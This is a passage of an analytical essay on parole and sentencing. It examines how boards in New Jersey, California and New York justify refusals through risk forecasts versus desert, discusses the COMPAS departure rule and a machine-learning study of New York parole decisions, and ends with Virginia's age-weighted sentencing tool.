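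In May 2022 the court reversed the refusal 3 to 2 and ordered Acoli's release. The majority held that even Van Pelt's report did not support a finding of substantial likelihood, and that the board had never said which crime it feared from a man of his age. The judges also cited federal figures on prisoners released at 65 or older, of whom 6.5% were convicted again and 4.1% went back to prison.

A board could reply that group figures do not settle an individual case and that it learned something at the hearing. The strength that this private information would need can be calculated. If *t* is 50%, the information must raise the odds of reoffending to even. A risk of 6.5% means odds of about 1 to 14, so whatever the board noticed would have to be about 14 times as common among prisoners who reoffend as among those who don't. Starting from Goorwitz's 28%, it would have to be about 2.6 times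 as common. Pauses and a flat manner in a 79-year-old are unlikely to be that informative. The Pennsylvania interviewers in Carroll's study also met prisoners face to face, and their ratings predicted nothing.

Justice Solomon, who wrote the dissent, relied on more than Acoli's manner. Acoli claimed that a bullet had grazed his head, but the record of his arrest showed no such wound. He said Barack Obama's election had changed his mind about violence, though he had told the board four years before that election that he already rejected it. He also did not deny asking a staff member for help sounding more convincing. These are good reasons to doubt his candor, but it is less clear why a man who lies about 1973 would be likely to commit a crime in his eighties.

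The dissent also describes the board's task as making "value judgments". Solomon meant judgments about the evidence and the prisoner's sincerity, which only people who have watched the prisoner can make. On this view the board is still forecasting rather than adding values, and appeal judges should defer to it because they have only a transcript. Other parts of the dissent do go beyond forecasting. Solomon dwelt on the gravity of murdering a police officer and called the majority's decision "a grave injustice to the victim". Releasing a harmless man is an injustice to his victim only if he deserves more punishment, and the 1979 Act had taken that question away from the board.

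A lower-court judge, Rothstadt, called the proceedings a "show hearing" with a "desired" result, which suggests that members wanted to keep a police killer in prison and presented this as a forecast. But they may have believed the forecast and been wrong, or they may have thought that even a small chance of another killing was too much, which is a different threshold from the Act's. The board would have written much the same decision in each case, because the Act accepts only one reason for refusal. Virginia's board can write openly that release would diminish the seriousness of the crime, but a New Jersey member who thinks so has to keep quiet about it or argue that the prisoner is dangerous.

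### "Lack of insight" in the Kiett case

The finding that Acoli lacked insight into his crime is a good candidate for that kind of translation, since it concerns the past but also seems to bear on the future. The board relied on lack of insight again in *Ralph Kiett v. New Jersey State Parole Board* (N.J. App. Div. 2023), this time with a risk score in the file. Kiett was a teenager when he stabbed a nineteen-year-old woman to death in 1982, and he was almost 56 at his hearing in 2021. A psychologist assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a risk tool. His score of 26 corresponded to a 28% chance of rearrest and a 21% chance of reconviction within two years. The psychologist thought him marginally suitable for parole, preferably through a halfway house.

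On the Acoli court's reading, a 28% chance of rearrest would hardly be a substantial likelihood of crime, so the board needed further grounds, which it found in Kiett's explanation of the murder. At earlier hearings he had blamed drugs and a violent home, and had said that he could not remember everything. In 2021 he offered a motive for the first time, saying he had connected the victim with two people who killed his dog. One member found the story contrived. The board concluded that he was only beginning to understand himself and still lacked insight. A prisoner in this position has little chance of satisfying the board, because it can hold either a failure to explain the crime or a late explanation against him.

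The appeal judges sent the case back, finding that the board had not explained how a lack of insight made another crime substantially likely. They followed their own court's 2022 ruling in Berta, where the board had treated a prisoner's insistence on his innocence in the same way. They also faulted the board for ignoring how young Kiett had been and how much he had matured since.

Error correction requires this of an overseer. If insight is the "broken leg" that the score missed, the board should be able to explain why insight changes the forecast. However, the opinion is unpublished and binds only the parties, and the judges ordered a new decision rather than Kiett's release. A board could comply by writing a longer explanation of the same refusal.

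### The looser test of 1997 and the Krug case

The 1979 Act originally had a stronger safeguard. At a second or later hearing, the board could refuse parole only because of information received since the previous hearing. Old crimes were not new information, so a prisoner who had stayed out of trouble since the last refusal was more or less certain of release. The rule stopped the original crime from blocking parole indefinitely, but it also made forecasts worse, because the board had to set aside an old criminal record that still helped to predict reoffending.

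A commission appointed by Governor Christine Todd Whitman complained about this, and in 1997 the legislature repealed the rule. It also loosened the main test for people sentenced later.

| Law | When the board may refuse | Is sufficient punishment a separate question? | Information at later hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 Act | Unless the prisoner will probably obey the law and release suits the welfare of society | Yes | All records |
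| 1979 Act | If a new crime is substantially likely | No, with an exception for older sentences | New information only |
| 1997 amendment | If the prisoner has not cooperated in rehabilitation, or if a breach of parole conditions is reasonably to be expected | No | All records |

The commission described "reasonable expectation" as a far less onerous standard. The board also has to predict something more common than a crime, since a parolee can breach a condition without breaking the criminal law. The other ground, failure to cooperate in rehabilitation, on its face requires no prediction. A prisoner who refused every class would fail this test even if he were too ill to hurt anybody. Under the 1979 Act, such a refusal mattered only as evidence of future crime.

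The board seems not to have applied the looser test to people sentenced before August 1997, but it did apply the repeal of the new-information rule to everyone. Fred Krug, who had murdered a woman in 1973 while on parole and attacked another woman three months later, challenged this use of the repeal. In January 2023, when he was in his mid-seventies, a panel of the board refused him parole by filling in a one-page form. It ticked twelve boxes about matters from before his previous hearing, such as the facts of the offense and his long record, and four that may have concerned something newer. It also ticked six in his favor and one for a substantial likelihood that he would commit a new crime.

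A form like this shows very little about how the panel reached its answer. Krug's history of offending on parole is decent evidence for a forecast, and a psychologist had rated him a moderate risk for future violence. But the same facts would support a judgment that he deserved to stay in prison. The panel may also have counted earlier convictions twice in its forecast, because it ticked several boxes about them and another for the risk assessment, and most risk assessments already include them.

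The New Jersey Supreme Court did not examine any of this, because it had agreed to decide only whether the repeal increased Krug's punishment retroactively. In August 2025 it held, by 6 votes to 1, that the repeal did not. It compared the rules after the repeal with the 1948 Act, which was in force when Krug committed the crime and had let the board consider everything. Krug objected that the board was choosing whichever Act made it easiest to refuse parole. The judges criticized the board for raising the 1948 Act so late and without supplying its text, but accepted the board's argument. In dissent, Justice Noriega wrote that the legislature had given prisoners better terms in 1979 and could not take them back while they were serving their sentences.

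### California after *In re Lawrence*

California is a better place to look for non-predictive reasons restated as predictions, because its courts announced a similar limit on a single day in 2008. Before then, the parole board and governors, who can reverse the board's decisions to release murderers, had usually refused parole because of the gravity of the crime.

The California Supreme Court's *In re Lawrence* (2008) concerned Sandra Lawrence, who killed her lover's wife in 1971 and surrendered eleven years later. She turned down a plea deal for two years in prison and received a life sentence after a jury convicted her. California's parole board found her suitable for parole four times between 1993 and 2005, and a governor reversed the decision each time. From 1993 on, five psychologists carried out twelve evaluations and concluded that she was no longer a significant danger.

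In 1994 Pete Wilson wrote that public safety might require a longer term, and that the board had not given enough weight to punishment in proportion to the crime. In 2004, when she had ten more years of good conduct, Arnold Schwarzenegger wrote that she had killed for an "incredibly petty" reason, and that this was enough to make her release an unreasonable risk to the public. Wilson had treated the crime partly as a reason for punishment, but Schwarzenegger treated it as evidence of danger. The change shows how easily the same fact can support either argument, though it does not prove that Schwarzenegger was disguising Wilson's view, since they were two different men.

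The California Supreme Court restored Lawrence's parole. It held that a grave offence can justify refusal only if it is evidence that the prisoner is dangerous now, and that a crime decades old may no longer be such evidence when everything else points to rehabilitation. But on the same day, in *In re Shaputis* (2008), it upheld the refusal of parole to a man who had murdered his wife after years of domestic violence, partly because he had failed to gain insight into that violence.

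When Shaputis's case returned, the California Supreme Court (2011) acknowledged that "a great many" parole refusals since *Lawrence* had focused on lack of insight. The lower court had suggested that parole authorities gave this reason because they had noticed it was the most likely to survive an appeal. The Supreme Court rebuked the lower court for speculating. In its view, officials had followed the law, which now directed them to consider the prisoner's current state of mind.

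Under both explanations, the phrase would become more common. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the people the board refused for lack of insight after 2008 were the same sort it had earlier refused because of the crime. If the reason had changed only in name, the board would have refused prisoners with grave crimes and low assessed risk about as often as before. The court gave no figures, and *"Insight" Into Life Crimes* (Paratore, 2016), a law student's review of the subject, described data on the board's practice as scarce.

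The California Lifer Newsletter (2011) published figures from a study by the advocacy group Life Support Alliance, based on hearing transcripts and a survey of nearly 500 prisoners. After *Lawrence*, commissioners still cited the crime in over 65% of refusals, and in nearly 27% it was the only reason. The group had an interest in the result, and it did not report how often commissioners cited "lack of insight" before and after the ruling. If its figures are roughly right, though, commissioners issued many refusals without giving a new reason.

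Governors adopted the new wording. In the Governor of California's *2012 Executive Report on Parole Review Decisions* (2012), the conclusion of one reversal relies on a finding of "current dangerousness" and does not mention proportionate punishment, which Wilson had cited openly. A governor could write this whether they had accepted *Lawrence* or had only learned what wording to use.

### Whether insight predicts reoffending

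If a lack of insight strongly predicted later violence, the suspicion would matter less, since boards would have good reason to cite it whatever their motives. Shaputis argued that major studies had found no relationship between the two. The majority answered that such disputes belong before the legislature or the board, and that rational people naturally consider why someone acted badly in the past when predicting what that person will do next. That is reasonable, but common sense may not be enough for accurate prediction, since Carroll's interviewers presumably had it too.

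In a separate opinion, Justice Goodwin Liu pointed out that boards use "lack of insight" both for prisoners who dispute the official account of the crime and for prisoners who admit it but cannot explain it well enough. Research has not shown that either failing reliably predicts reoffending by itself. A lack of remorse can be a sign of an antisocial personality, which is associated with more reoffending, so a finding that a prisoner lacks insight may be informative in some cases. Liu therefore wanted the board to explain the link to danger each time, especially where psychologists consistently rated the risk as low. Otherwise, he warned, lack of insight could become "a new talisman" that made almost every prisoner with a life sentence unsuitable for parole.

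Paratore cites more favorable research, in which a person's tendency to feel guilt and shame helped to predict later crime. But a trait that psychologists study is different from an impression of remorse at a hearing, where every prisoner knows what the board hopes to hear. Articulate prisoners will also do better than others. In a 2007 case that Liu discussed, a prisoner named Roderick could say little about his crimes except that they were "stupid" and connected with drink. Every psychologist since 1999 had rated him no more dangerous than an average citizen, and the appeal court overturned the refusal of parole. Courts have kept adding such limits. Brodheim reports in *California*, an article for *Prison Legal News*, that an appeal court held in 2013 that a board cannot infer a lack of insight when a prisoner accepts responsibility and shows genuine remorse.

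### Does the sentence already settle desert?

New Jersey's restriction assumes that the sentencing judge has already accounted for what the prisoner deserves. Suppose a judge gives one man a minimum of ten years for robbery and another a minimum of thirty years for murder. The second minimum is twenty years longer because murder is worse. If the board keeps the second man in prison after thirty years because murder is so serious, it counts the seriousness of his crime twice, which defenders of error correction object to.

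If the seriousness of the crime is reason enough to deny parole at the first hearing, it is also reason enough at every later one, because the crime will be just as serious in three years' time. A sentence with parole then becomes a sentence without it. The California court made a similar point when it called the circumstances of Lawrence's crime "immutable".

California let its board consider desert, but in a separate step. For murders as old as Lawrence's, the board chose a base term from a table according to how serious the crime was. In 1993 it gave her the maximum of 204 months and took off 40 for good conduct, which left 13 years and 8 months. By late 2002 she had served about 18 years. A separate opinion in the California Supreme Court's *In re Lawrence* explains that seriousness matters mainly for setting this term, and that the board needs a link to present danger before it can refuse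 a release date altogether. Wilson had also complained that her base term was too short, and whether or not he was right, the setting of that term was the proper place to argue about desert.

Limiting retributivism, a theory of punishment associated with the criminologist Norval Morris, supports a similar division of labor. It holds that nobody can say a crime deserves exactly 22 years, but people can agree on a range outside which a sentence would be plainly too short or too long. Within that range, the sentence may depend on other aims, such as public safety. On this theory, a board that considers only risk between the minimum and the maximum is doing what it should. It can keep a dangerous prisoner past the minimum without exceeding what the person deserves, and it has no reason based on desert alone to keep a prisoner who is harmless.

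One reply is that the minimum may be only a floor. Kiett's sentence was life, with no parole for thirty years. A judge who imposes that sentence might mean that thirty years is enough, or that every such murderer should serve at least thirty years and the worst should serve longer. On the second reading, a board that weighs the seriousness of a particular murder is completing the judge's work, not counting the seriousness twice. But without a standard for how much longer, the board would again face the problem that the crime never changes. New Jersey's legislature avoided this by treating the punishment as complete once the prisoner becomes eligible for parole.

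A stronger reply concerns indeterminate sentences, which leave the release date open. Before 1979, New Jersey judges passed sentences knowing that the board would later consider whether the punishment had been sufficient. If the board stops doing so, nobody decides whether those prisoners have been punished enough. The state's Supreme Court accepted this argument in Trantino's 1982 appeal. It held that, for people sentenced before the new code, eligibility for parole did not necessarily mean that the punishment was complete. The board still had to consider whether it was, but only in terms of the prisoner's potential for rehabilitation.

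Acoli belonged to this group, since his sentence dated from 1974. The old parole law set his first parole date, and no judge had found that about twenty years was enough punishment for the murder of a police officer. Yet the majority in 2022 wrote that he had presumptively served the punitive part of his sentence by the time he became eligible, and did not discuss the exception. The board could have argued openly that his punishment was incomplete, but it argued instead that a sick man of 79 was substantially likely to commit a crime. It might well have lost the argument about punishment, because even the 1982 ruling did not allow the gravity of a crime to justify refusal by itself, but judges could have examined that argument on its merits.

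## New York's rule on explaining departures from a low score

In New York, unlike New Jersey, a parole board member who thinks a prisoner deserves more punishment can say so in the decision. Since 2017, though, a regulation has required the board to give an individual reason when it refuses parole and departs from a low risk score. Judges disagree about whether a refusal based on the crime itself counts as such a departure.

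### Three grounds and a risk tool

Under the state's Executive Law, the board must consider three questions before it grants parole: whether there is a reasonable probability that the prisoner will "live and remain at liberty without violating the law", whether release is compatible with the welfare of society, and whether release would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". In their Vera Institute of Justice study, *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) read this as a presumption of imprisonment, because the prisoner has to satisfy the board on all three.

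The first ground is a forecast, although the law sets no threshold for how probable good behavior has to be. The second is vague enough to cover danger, a victim's distress or public opinion. The third is not a prediction, like the Virginia board's reason about diminishing the crime. The law also lists eight factors, such as the prison record, release plans and the victim's statement, and lets the board decide how much weight to give them.

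In 2011 the legislature told the board to adopt written procedures using "risk and needs principles" to measure rehabilitation and the chances of success after release. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) describes this as an attempt to turn the board's attention from the original crime to the risk of a new one. The board adopted COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which rates each prisoner as low, medium or high on several scales. Some scales forecast risks such as felony violence, arrest and absconding, while others, such as history of violence and prison misconduct, mostly describe the past.

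The legislature did not change the three grounds. That October the board's chair told members that the statutory criteria were the same, and for several years the board treated COMPAS as one more factor. Jorge Linares, a prisoner, challenged this in the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals. At the argument in *Matter of Jorge Linares v Andrea W. Evans* (2015), his lawyer, Alfred O'Connor, asked for a rule requiring the board to give reasons whenever it overrode the tool. Such a rule already covered some 40,000 assessments a year by probation officers. Without a rule for the board, O'Connor said, members could follow COMPAS when it showed a high risk and ignore it otherwise.

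One of the judges asked whether the board would still have to go through the forecast if the third ground would decide the case. O'Connor thought so, but conceded that nobody claimed COMPAS addressed the third ground, and that the board could agree a prisoner was unlikely to reoffend and still keep him in prison.

Section 8002.2(a) of the parole regulations, introduced in 2017, is close to what O'Connor wanted. It says that the board "shall be guided by" risk and needs principles, including the scores. If a decision "denying release" departs from the scores, the board must specify the scale and "provide an individualized reason for such departure". The next section, *Post-interview requirements and considerations*, separately requires detailed and individual reasons for every denial, whatever the scores.

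The departure rule covers only denials. A panel that releases somebody with a high score for violence doesn't have to name the scale it doubts or explain why. There is a good argument for treating denials and releases differently, since a person denied parole stays in prison and needs reasons to appeal or prepare for the next hearing. But a panel can also be wrong when it releases someone. Patrick Gallivan, a Republican state senator and former parole commissioner, told Porceng (2023), in *Nobody Knows What That Means*, that some members joined the board determined to release people whatever the law said. The rule produces no record that would help anyone check his claim.

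### Whether a refusal because of the crime is a departure

In the regulation, "departs" could mean that the board's decision goes against the score or that the board disagrees with the score. In the first sense, every refusal to release a low-risk prisoner is a departure. In the second, a board departs only if it thinks the risk is higher than the tool's estimate. In the earlier example, the board that added 0.5 for seriousness accepted the 6% forecast and refused release anyway, so it would have nothing to explain under the second reading.

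| Ground for refusing a low-risk prisoner | Does it contradict the score? |
|---|---|
| The prisoner will probably break the law | Yes |
| Release is incompatible with the welfare of society | Judges disagree |
| Release would deprecate the seriousness of the crime | No, though some panels call it a departure |

Most of the cases come from New York's Supreme Court, which despite its name is a trial court where one judge's ruling doesn't bind another. *Hill v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2020), from the Supreme Court in New York County, concerned George Hill, who shot and permanently injured a police officer in 1991, when he was 19. His sentence was 20 years to life, and by 2020 he had served more than 28. He had earned three degrees, and his COMPAS scores were low except for a medium score for history of violence. The board denied him parole in January 2019, at his sixth hearing, and again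 in 2020.

The judge annulled the refusal and ordered a new hearing before different members. The board had not explained why Hill was dangerous when his scores were low, and seemed to have looked only at the crime. The board had cited all three grounds, including a reasonable probability that he would break the law, so it had contradicted the score on any reading of the regulation. *Hill* therefore doesn't settle what a board should do if it accepts the score and objects only to the crime.

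*Robinson v Stanford* (2019), from the Supreme Court in Dutchess County, goes further. Dexter Robinson had the lowest possible ratings for felony violence, rearrest and absconding. The board found his release incompatible with the welfare of society, and the judge held that this "directly contradicts" the scores. The board therefore had to name the scales it rejected and say why. (The same judge had upheld the refusal two months earlier and changed course when Robinson pointed out the overlooked regulation.)

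Another judge of the same court took the opposite view in *Matter of Foy v New York State Parole Bd* (2024). In 2001 Kenneth Foy shot a woman who had refused to speak to him, paralyzing her from the neck down, and the next day he fired at police officers who came to arrest him. After about 21 years in prison, his risk and needs scores were low. The board said it had weighed the scores but found the crime more compelling, and that release would "trivialize the harm" to his victims. It did not say he was likely to reoffend.

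Foy argued that a finding about the welfare of society was a departure. The judge disagreed, because the board had never said it doubted a particular score. If every refusal of a low-risk prisoner counted as a departure, the judge reasoned, the board would have to explain away the low scores each time. The judge also thought the board could consider how Foy's release would affect the woman he had shot. Releasing him would distress her even if he never committed another crime, so a low score is no evidence that she would be spared that distress.

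*Robinson* and *Foy* can be reconciled if the meaning of "welfare of society" depends on the board's explanation. Robinson's board didn't explain the phrase, and the natural reading was that it thought him dangerous. Foy's board said the phrase referred to harm already done. On this view, a finding about welfare departs from the score only when it rests on danger, and the board has to make clear whether it means danger or past harm. Neither judge put it this way, but this reading fits the regulation's wording and O'Connor's concession better than treating every such finding alike.

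Some panels call their refusals departures when they could have avoided the word. In *Green v Towns* (2024), another ruling from New York County, the board refused parole to Yvette Green, who was serving 25 years to life for the murder of a child in her care. It wrote that it departed from her low scores, "particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", and gave no reason. In court it pointed to her lack of judgment and compassion at the time of the crime. The judge set the decision aside, partly because the board had failed to specify a scale, although it had named three. The lack of a reason was the stronger objection, since nothing in the assessment suggested that the crime still made her dangerous.

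If the board was judging what Green deserved, its decision to parole her boyfriend in 2023 raises another difficulty. He was convicted of the same murder and received the same sentence, and the judge noted that his actions had directly caused the child's death. A board that weighs seriousness should be able to explain why it treated the two differently, though different panels may have decided the cases and he may have had a better record in prison.

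### What the appeal courts have required

Appeal courts intervene only when the board's refusal shows "irrationality bordering on impropriety", and then they usually order another interview rather than release. In *King v. Stanford* (2016), which Heller and colleagues quote, an appeal court said that COMPAS "cannot mandate a particular result". The ruling predates the departure rule, which doesn't make the scores binding either.

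In December 2024, the New York Appellate Division, Third Department, upheld the denial of parole to a man who had killed a security officer and had a low COMPAS score (*Matter of John Willis Richard v Chan Woo Lee*, 2024). The board had noted the score along with his crimes, violence in jail, an "extensive" disciplinary record and a lack of remorse. The judges thought this was enough and did not discuss whether the denial was a departure from the score. Several of these facts could have supported a higher risk forecast, so this would have been a good case in which to ask the board which scale it doubted and why.

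Another appeal court, the Second Department, found a refusal of parole irrational in a case summarized in New York Appellate Digest's *Denial of Parole Was Irrational*. The prisoner had killed a 14-year-old acquaintance when he was 17, and had since earned three college degrees and received a low COMPAS rating. Judges can therefore give a low score heavy weight even when they do not rely on the departure rule.

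Appeal courts have also held that the board may not refuse parole *solely* because the crime was serious, at least without aggravating circumstances. In practice, the board can still rely on the third ground if it considers everything else and then gives the crime the most weight. The judge in *Foy* also treated the victim's injuries as an aggravating factor separate from the seriousness of the offence, and a careful panel can nearly always find something similar in a violent crime.

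If other judges follow *Foy*, a New York board member who vaguely fears danger, but has no evidence strong enough to outweigh a low score, has an incentive to write about the crime instead. The incentive in New Jersey is the opposite, because a member there who cares about punishment has to write about danger. New York's rule was supposed to improve the board's forecasts by making the board defend them, but under *Foy* a panel can avoid the rule by leaving its forecast out of the decision.

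### Reasons in 168 refusals

Heller and colleagues studied 168 transcripts of hearings between 2009 and 2021 that ended in refusal. The 122 prisoners were serving life sentences. In 85% of the transcripts, the prisoner had low scores for violence and arrest. The researchers sorted the board's reasons into those about the original crime and those about current public safety.

| Reason for refusal | Share of transcripts |
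|---|---|
| Original crime only | 60% |
| Original crime and public safety | 30% |
| Public safety only | 10% |

On the narrower reading of "departs", the regulation would not apply to the 60%, because the board did not contradict the scores. It would apply to most of the other 40%. Only 3% of the prisoners refused on safety grounds had a high score for violence and arrest, so the board must usually have either thought the tool too optimistic or ignored it.

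The explanations the researchers quote are not much help. In one decision from 2021, the panel departed from low scores "as these factors must be weighed against the magnitude of your crime", which doesn't dispute the forecast. In another, the panel was concerned that a prisoner whose crime involved domestic violence still had "an inflated opinion of yourself". That at least concerns the prisoner's present character, but the panel did not connect it to a higher risk. Heller and colleagues conclude that commissioners mostly comply with the duty to give individual reasons, but the reasons usually concern the crime or have no clear bearing on safety.

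The sample is a poor basis for estimating how often New York refuses low-risk prisoners. The transcripts came from the Parole Preparation Project, a group that helps people serving life sentences, usually after an earlier refusal. The researchers excluded the few hearings that ended in release. They also dropped seven refusals that cited the welfare of society, because there were too few to analyze, so the study provides no evidence about that ground for refusal, on which *Robinson* and *Foy* disagree. Many of the hearings took place before 2017, so the study doesn't show whether the departure rule changed anything.

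The sample does show that the board often gives the crime as its whole reason. Heller and colleagues object that the sentencing judge has already taken the crime into account. New Jersey's legislature accepted this double-counting argument. It is harder to know whether the stated reason is the real one. According to Porceng, the board's training documents contain sample language for decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Appeals ruled that the state could keep those documents secret.

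### Comparing the board with a risk-based ranking

Laqueur and Copus studied a much larger group, 19,713 men who had parole hearings in New York between 2012 and 2015. They trained a machine-learning model on the 4,168 who were released on parole, using 91 facts such as age, sentence and arrest history. The model predicted any arrest and arrest for a violent felony within three years of release. Its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for violent felony arrest, and its predictions were well calibrated for the people released.

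This model is not COMPAS, and the board never saw its predictions. The study therefore measures how far the board's decisions differed from a ranking by predicted risk, not how often the board overrode COMPAS.

About 80% of hearings ended in refusal, which makes the selective labels problem severe. If the board had private information that the people it refused were dangerous, a model trained on the people it released would underestimate the risk posed by those it refused. Laqueur and Copus made three checks for this bias.

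The first test used 3,642 people who were refused and then had a second hearing by the end of 2015. The researchers built another model to predict the board's decisions from the recorded facts. If the board had refused these people because of damaging facts missing from the data, it should have released fewer of them at the second hearing than the model predicted. The model predicted that 20% would be released, and the board released 24%. They may have changed between hearings, but those with the best predicted chances at the first hearing were also released most often at the second, which would be odd if hidden facts had ruled them all out. Lasting private information therefore does not seem to explain much of the board's decision to refuse them.

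The second check followed 6,784 men who were refused parole and left prison when their sentences ended. The model was accurate about arrests in general but underestimated violence, predicting a rate of 9% when the actual rate was 11.7%. So the board may have noticed some danger the model missed. The typical gap between the last hearing and release was only nine months, too short for most people's risk to change greatly. However, the check leaves out everyone with a maximum sentence of life, because those sentences never end. These are the prisoners whose crimes weigh most heavily in the board's decisions.

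For the third check, the researchers used 2017, when the release rate rose to 31% without any obvious change in who was applying. Many of the men released that year would probably have been refused in earlier years. The model predicted that 15% of all the men released in 2017 would be arrested within a year, and 17.6% were. If the whole error came from the additional people released, their risk was about 50% higher than predicted. The prediction for violent arrests, 3%, was correct.

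To be cautious, Laqueur and Copus repeated their estimates assuming that everyone the board refused was twice as risky as the model predicted. Even then, the board could have raised its 2015 release rate from 20% to 49% without increasing the rate of arrests, either for violent crime or for any crime, among those released. If the predictions were right, it could have released 80%.

If the board releases more men, more will be arrested even if the arrest rate stays the same. Suppose 1,000 men apply. If the board releases 200 and 33% are arrested within three years, that is 66 men. If it releases 490 and the rate is the same, about 162 are arrested. Some of the additional arrests would otherwise have happened later, after the men finished their sentences, but the releases would also lead to some crimes that prison would have prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on the threshold.

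The comparison at the same release rate avoids this problem. If the board had still released 200 men but chosen those with the lowest risk, about 34 would have been arrested instead of 66, even if the estimated risk of the men it refused is doubled. Violent arrests would also have fallen by about half. Someone who cared only about reoffending would therefore have no reason to prefer the board's choices.

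### Whether the board was pursuing other aims

The board was supposed to consider more than reoffending. Laqueur and Copus concede that it may lawfully consider retribution and other aims, which their comparison leaves out (an "omitted payoff"). They therefore can't tell whether the board predicted reoffending poorly or gave priority to another aim.

Among the men released, only about 1% of those convicted of second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. This is suggestive evidence that the board demanded a much lower risk from murderers because of what they had done, since applying one risk threshold to everybody would be unlikely to produce so large a gap.

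Murderers made up 18% of the men granted parole and 13% of those denied it, so the board granted them parole at a slightly higher rate than average. But their risk was so low that a board ranking people by risk would have released many more of them. Averages can mislead, though, because a murderer who only just won release may have been much riskier than the typical one.

The board might instead have feared a second murder more than other violent crimes. Laqueur and Copus tested this. Of the 4,168 men released, 21 were arrested for murder. Choosing the same number of men by predicted violence, from those whose later records were known, would have reduced this to 14. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they don't suggest that the board was especially good at preventing murder. Fear of blame remains a possible explanation, since a commissioner takes a greater political risk by releasing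 a murderer than by releasing a burglar. No ground in the statute permits that reason, though one does permit desert.

Laqueur and Copus give two replies to the omitted-payoff objection. The first is that many people think risk should be the central question in parole, and even those who value retribution usually agree that risk matters. The second is that, to the extent that the law allows other aims, their estimate of the loss is an evaluation of the law as well as of the board.

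This second reply is a good one if the estimate is treated only as a measure of the extra imprisonment and reoffending that result when the board can put other things before risk. Legislators still have to judge whether that amount is too high. Someone who believes that many murderers should serve more than the minimum may accept it, and calling all of it a loss of welfare gives that person's aim no value. But part of it comes from bad forecasts and political caution, which even a committed retributivist has no reason to accept.

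The board's other aims also justify some departures better than others. The third ground allows the board to refuse release to a low-risk murderer, but not to release a high-risk burglar because burglary is less serious, since a prisoner must pass the forecast too. Laqueur and Copus found that the board released many high-risk people, and those decisions look much more like errors, or at least like a very generous reading of "reasonable probability". Yet the departure rule requires the board to give reasons only when it refuses release, which it can lawfully do without disputing the score.

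### Release rates since the rule, and proposals to change it

The board has become more lenient since the years in the study. Its release rate rose to about 43% in 2018. Heller and colleagues give 40% for 2019 and 41% for 2020. In October 2025, 296 of 662 scheduled appearances (45%) ended in release, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates*. These sources count slightly different groups, so small differences between their rates mean little.

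The departure rule may have contributed to the rise, but the governor also appointed six new commissioners in 2017, after bad publicity about the board. Laqueur and Copus estimate that a risk-based board could still have released almost 50% more people in 2018 at the same arrest rate, again doubling the risk of those refused. They also found that the board could have eliminated racial disparities with almost no loss of these gains. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law at NYU School of Law (2025) reports that the racial gap in release rates has since widened.

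Several bills would change what the board has to explain. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1861* would make the risk assessment presumptive evidence of the risk of reoffending, and require the board to give detailed reasons if it overrode the assessment in deciding whether the prisoner would obey the law. Like *Foy*, the bill ties the duty to explain to the forecast, and its wording is broad enough to cover releases as well as refusals.

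A 2017 bill in the New York State Senate would have deleted the third ground and kept the other two. That might have changed little, because Foy's board cited the welfare of society to make the same point about trivializing harm. The Fair and Timely Parole bill, also in the Senate, would delete all three. According to Porceng, the board would have to release prisoners who had served their minimum sentences unless it could explain how they threatened public safety. New York's law would then be much like New Jersey's, and the state would probably have the same difficulty with board members who describe an old crime as a present danger. *Parole reform inches closer as proponents push lawmakers* (Lau, 2026) reported in May that parole legislation was gaining momentum.

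A narrower proposal, made by the corrections department in 2025 and supported by the NYU center, would require the board to give "great weight" to the characteristics of youth. WSHU (2025) reports that in 2019 a federal judge ruled New York's parole process unconstitutional for people serving life for crimes they committed as minors. The regulations already mention both the "diminished culpability of youth" and a prisoner's growth since the crime. Growth can improve a forecast, but diminished culpability concerns how much punishment the person deserved, and it would favor release even if the forecast stayed the same.

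## Virginia judges who were lenient to young defendants

Young defendants deserve less punishment because of their age, a principle reflected in New York's regulations, but they are also more likely to commit further crimes, and a risk score measures only that likelihood. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves leniency may therefore have to depart from the score even when it is accurate. Sentencing records from Virginia suggest that judges there often did so.

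### How youth raises risk and lowers blame

*Breaking open the "black box"* (Sawyer, 2018) summarizes a 2018 paper in which the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin call youth a "double-edged sword". They partly reconstructed the formula behind the violence score in COMPAS, the tool New York's parole board uses, and attributed roughly 60% of the score to age. Eighteen-year-olds scored twice as high, on average, as 40-year-olds. The reconstruction was incomplete, since the data available to them explained only 72% of the variation in scores. Age also weighed heavily in seven other tools with public formulas, where being 18 instead of 50 counted at least as much as a substantial criminal record.

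These weights are defensible as forecasts, because young people commit more crime. But courts also regard young people as less to blame for what they do. Suppose a judge jails a defendant when 5*p* + *b* exceeds 1, where *p* is the probability of a new felony and *b* measures how much the person is to blame. A 40-year-old thief has a *p* of 10% and a *b* of 0.4. A 19-year-old who committed the same theft has a higher *p*, 14%, but a lower *b*, 0.2. Both sums are 0.9, so both defendants get probation. If the judge takes *p* from the score and forgets to lower *b* for the 19-year-old, the sum is 1.1 and the 19-year-old goes to jail.

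Stevenson and Slobogin worry about a worse outcome, in which a judge who sees only the words "high risk" reads them as a comment on the defendant's character and *raises* *b*, even though the score is high mainly because the defendant is young. Judges are more likely to make this mistake if they don't know what goes into the score. In a survey of Virginia judges that Sawyer cites, only 29% were very familiar with their tool, and 22% were slightly familiar or not familiar at all.

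### Virginia's sentencing tool

When Virginia abolished parole in 1994, it also lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to Garrett (2019), the state made room in its prisons by using risk assessment to lock up fewer nonviolent offenders. It aimed to divert 25% of them from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a tool to choose which offenders to divert, and courts statewide began using it in July 2002.

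An early version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how Virginia's risk score worked. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the ordinary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for facts such as gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only nine. If the total fell below a cut-off, a box was ticked on the judge's cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment, which meant probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail. The score ranked defendants but gave no probability of reoffending.

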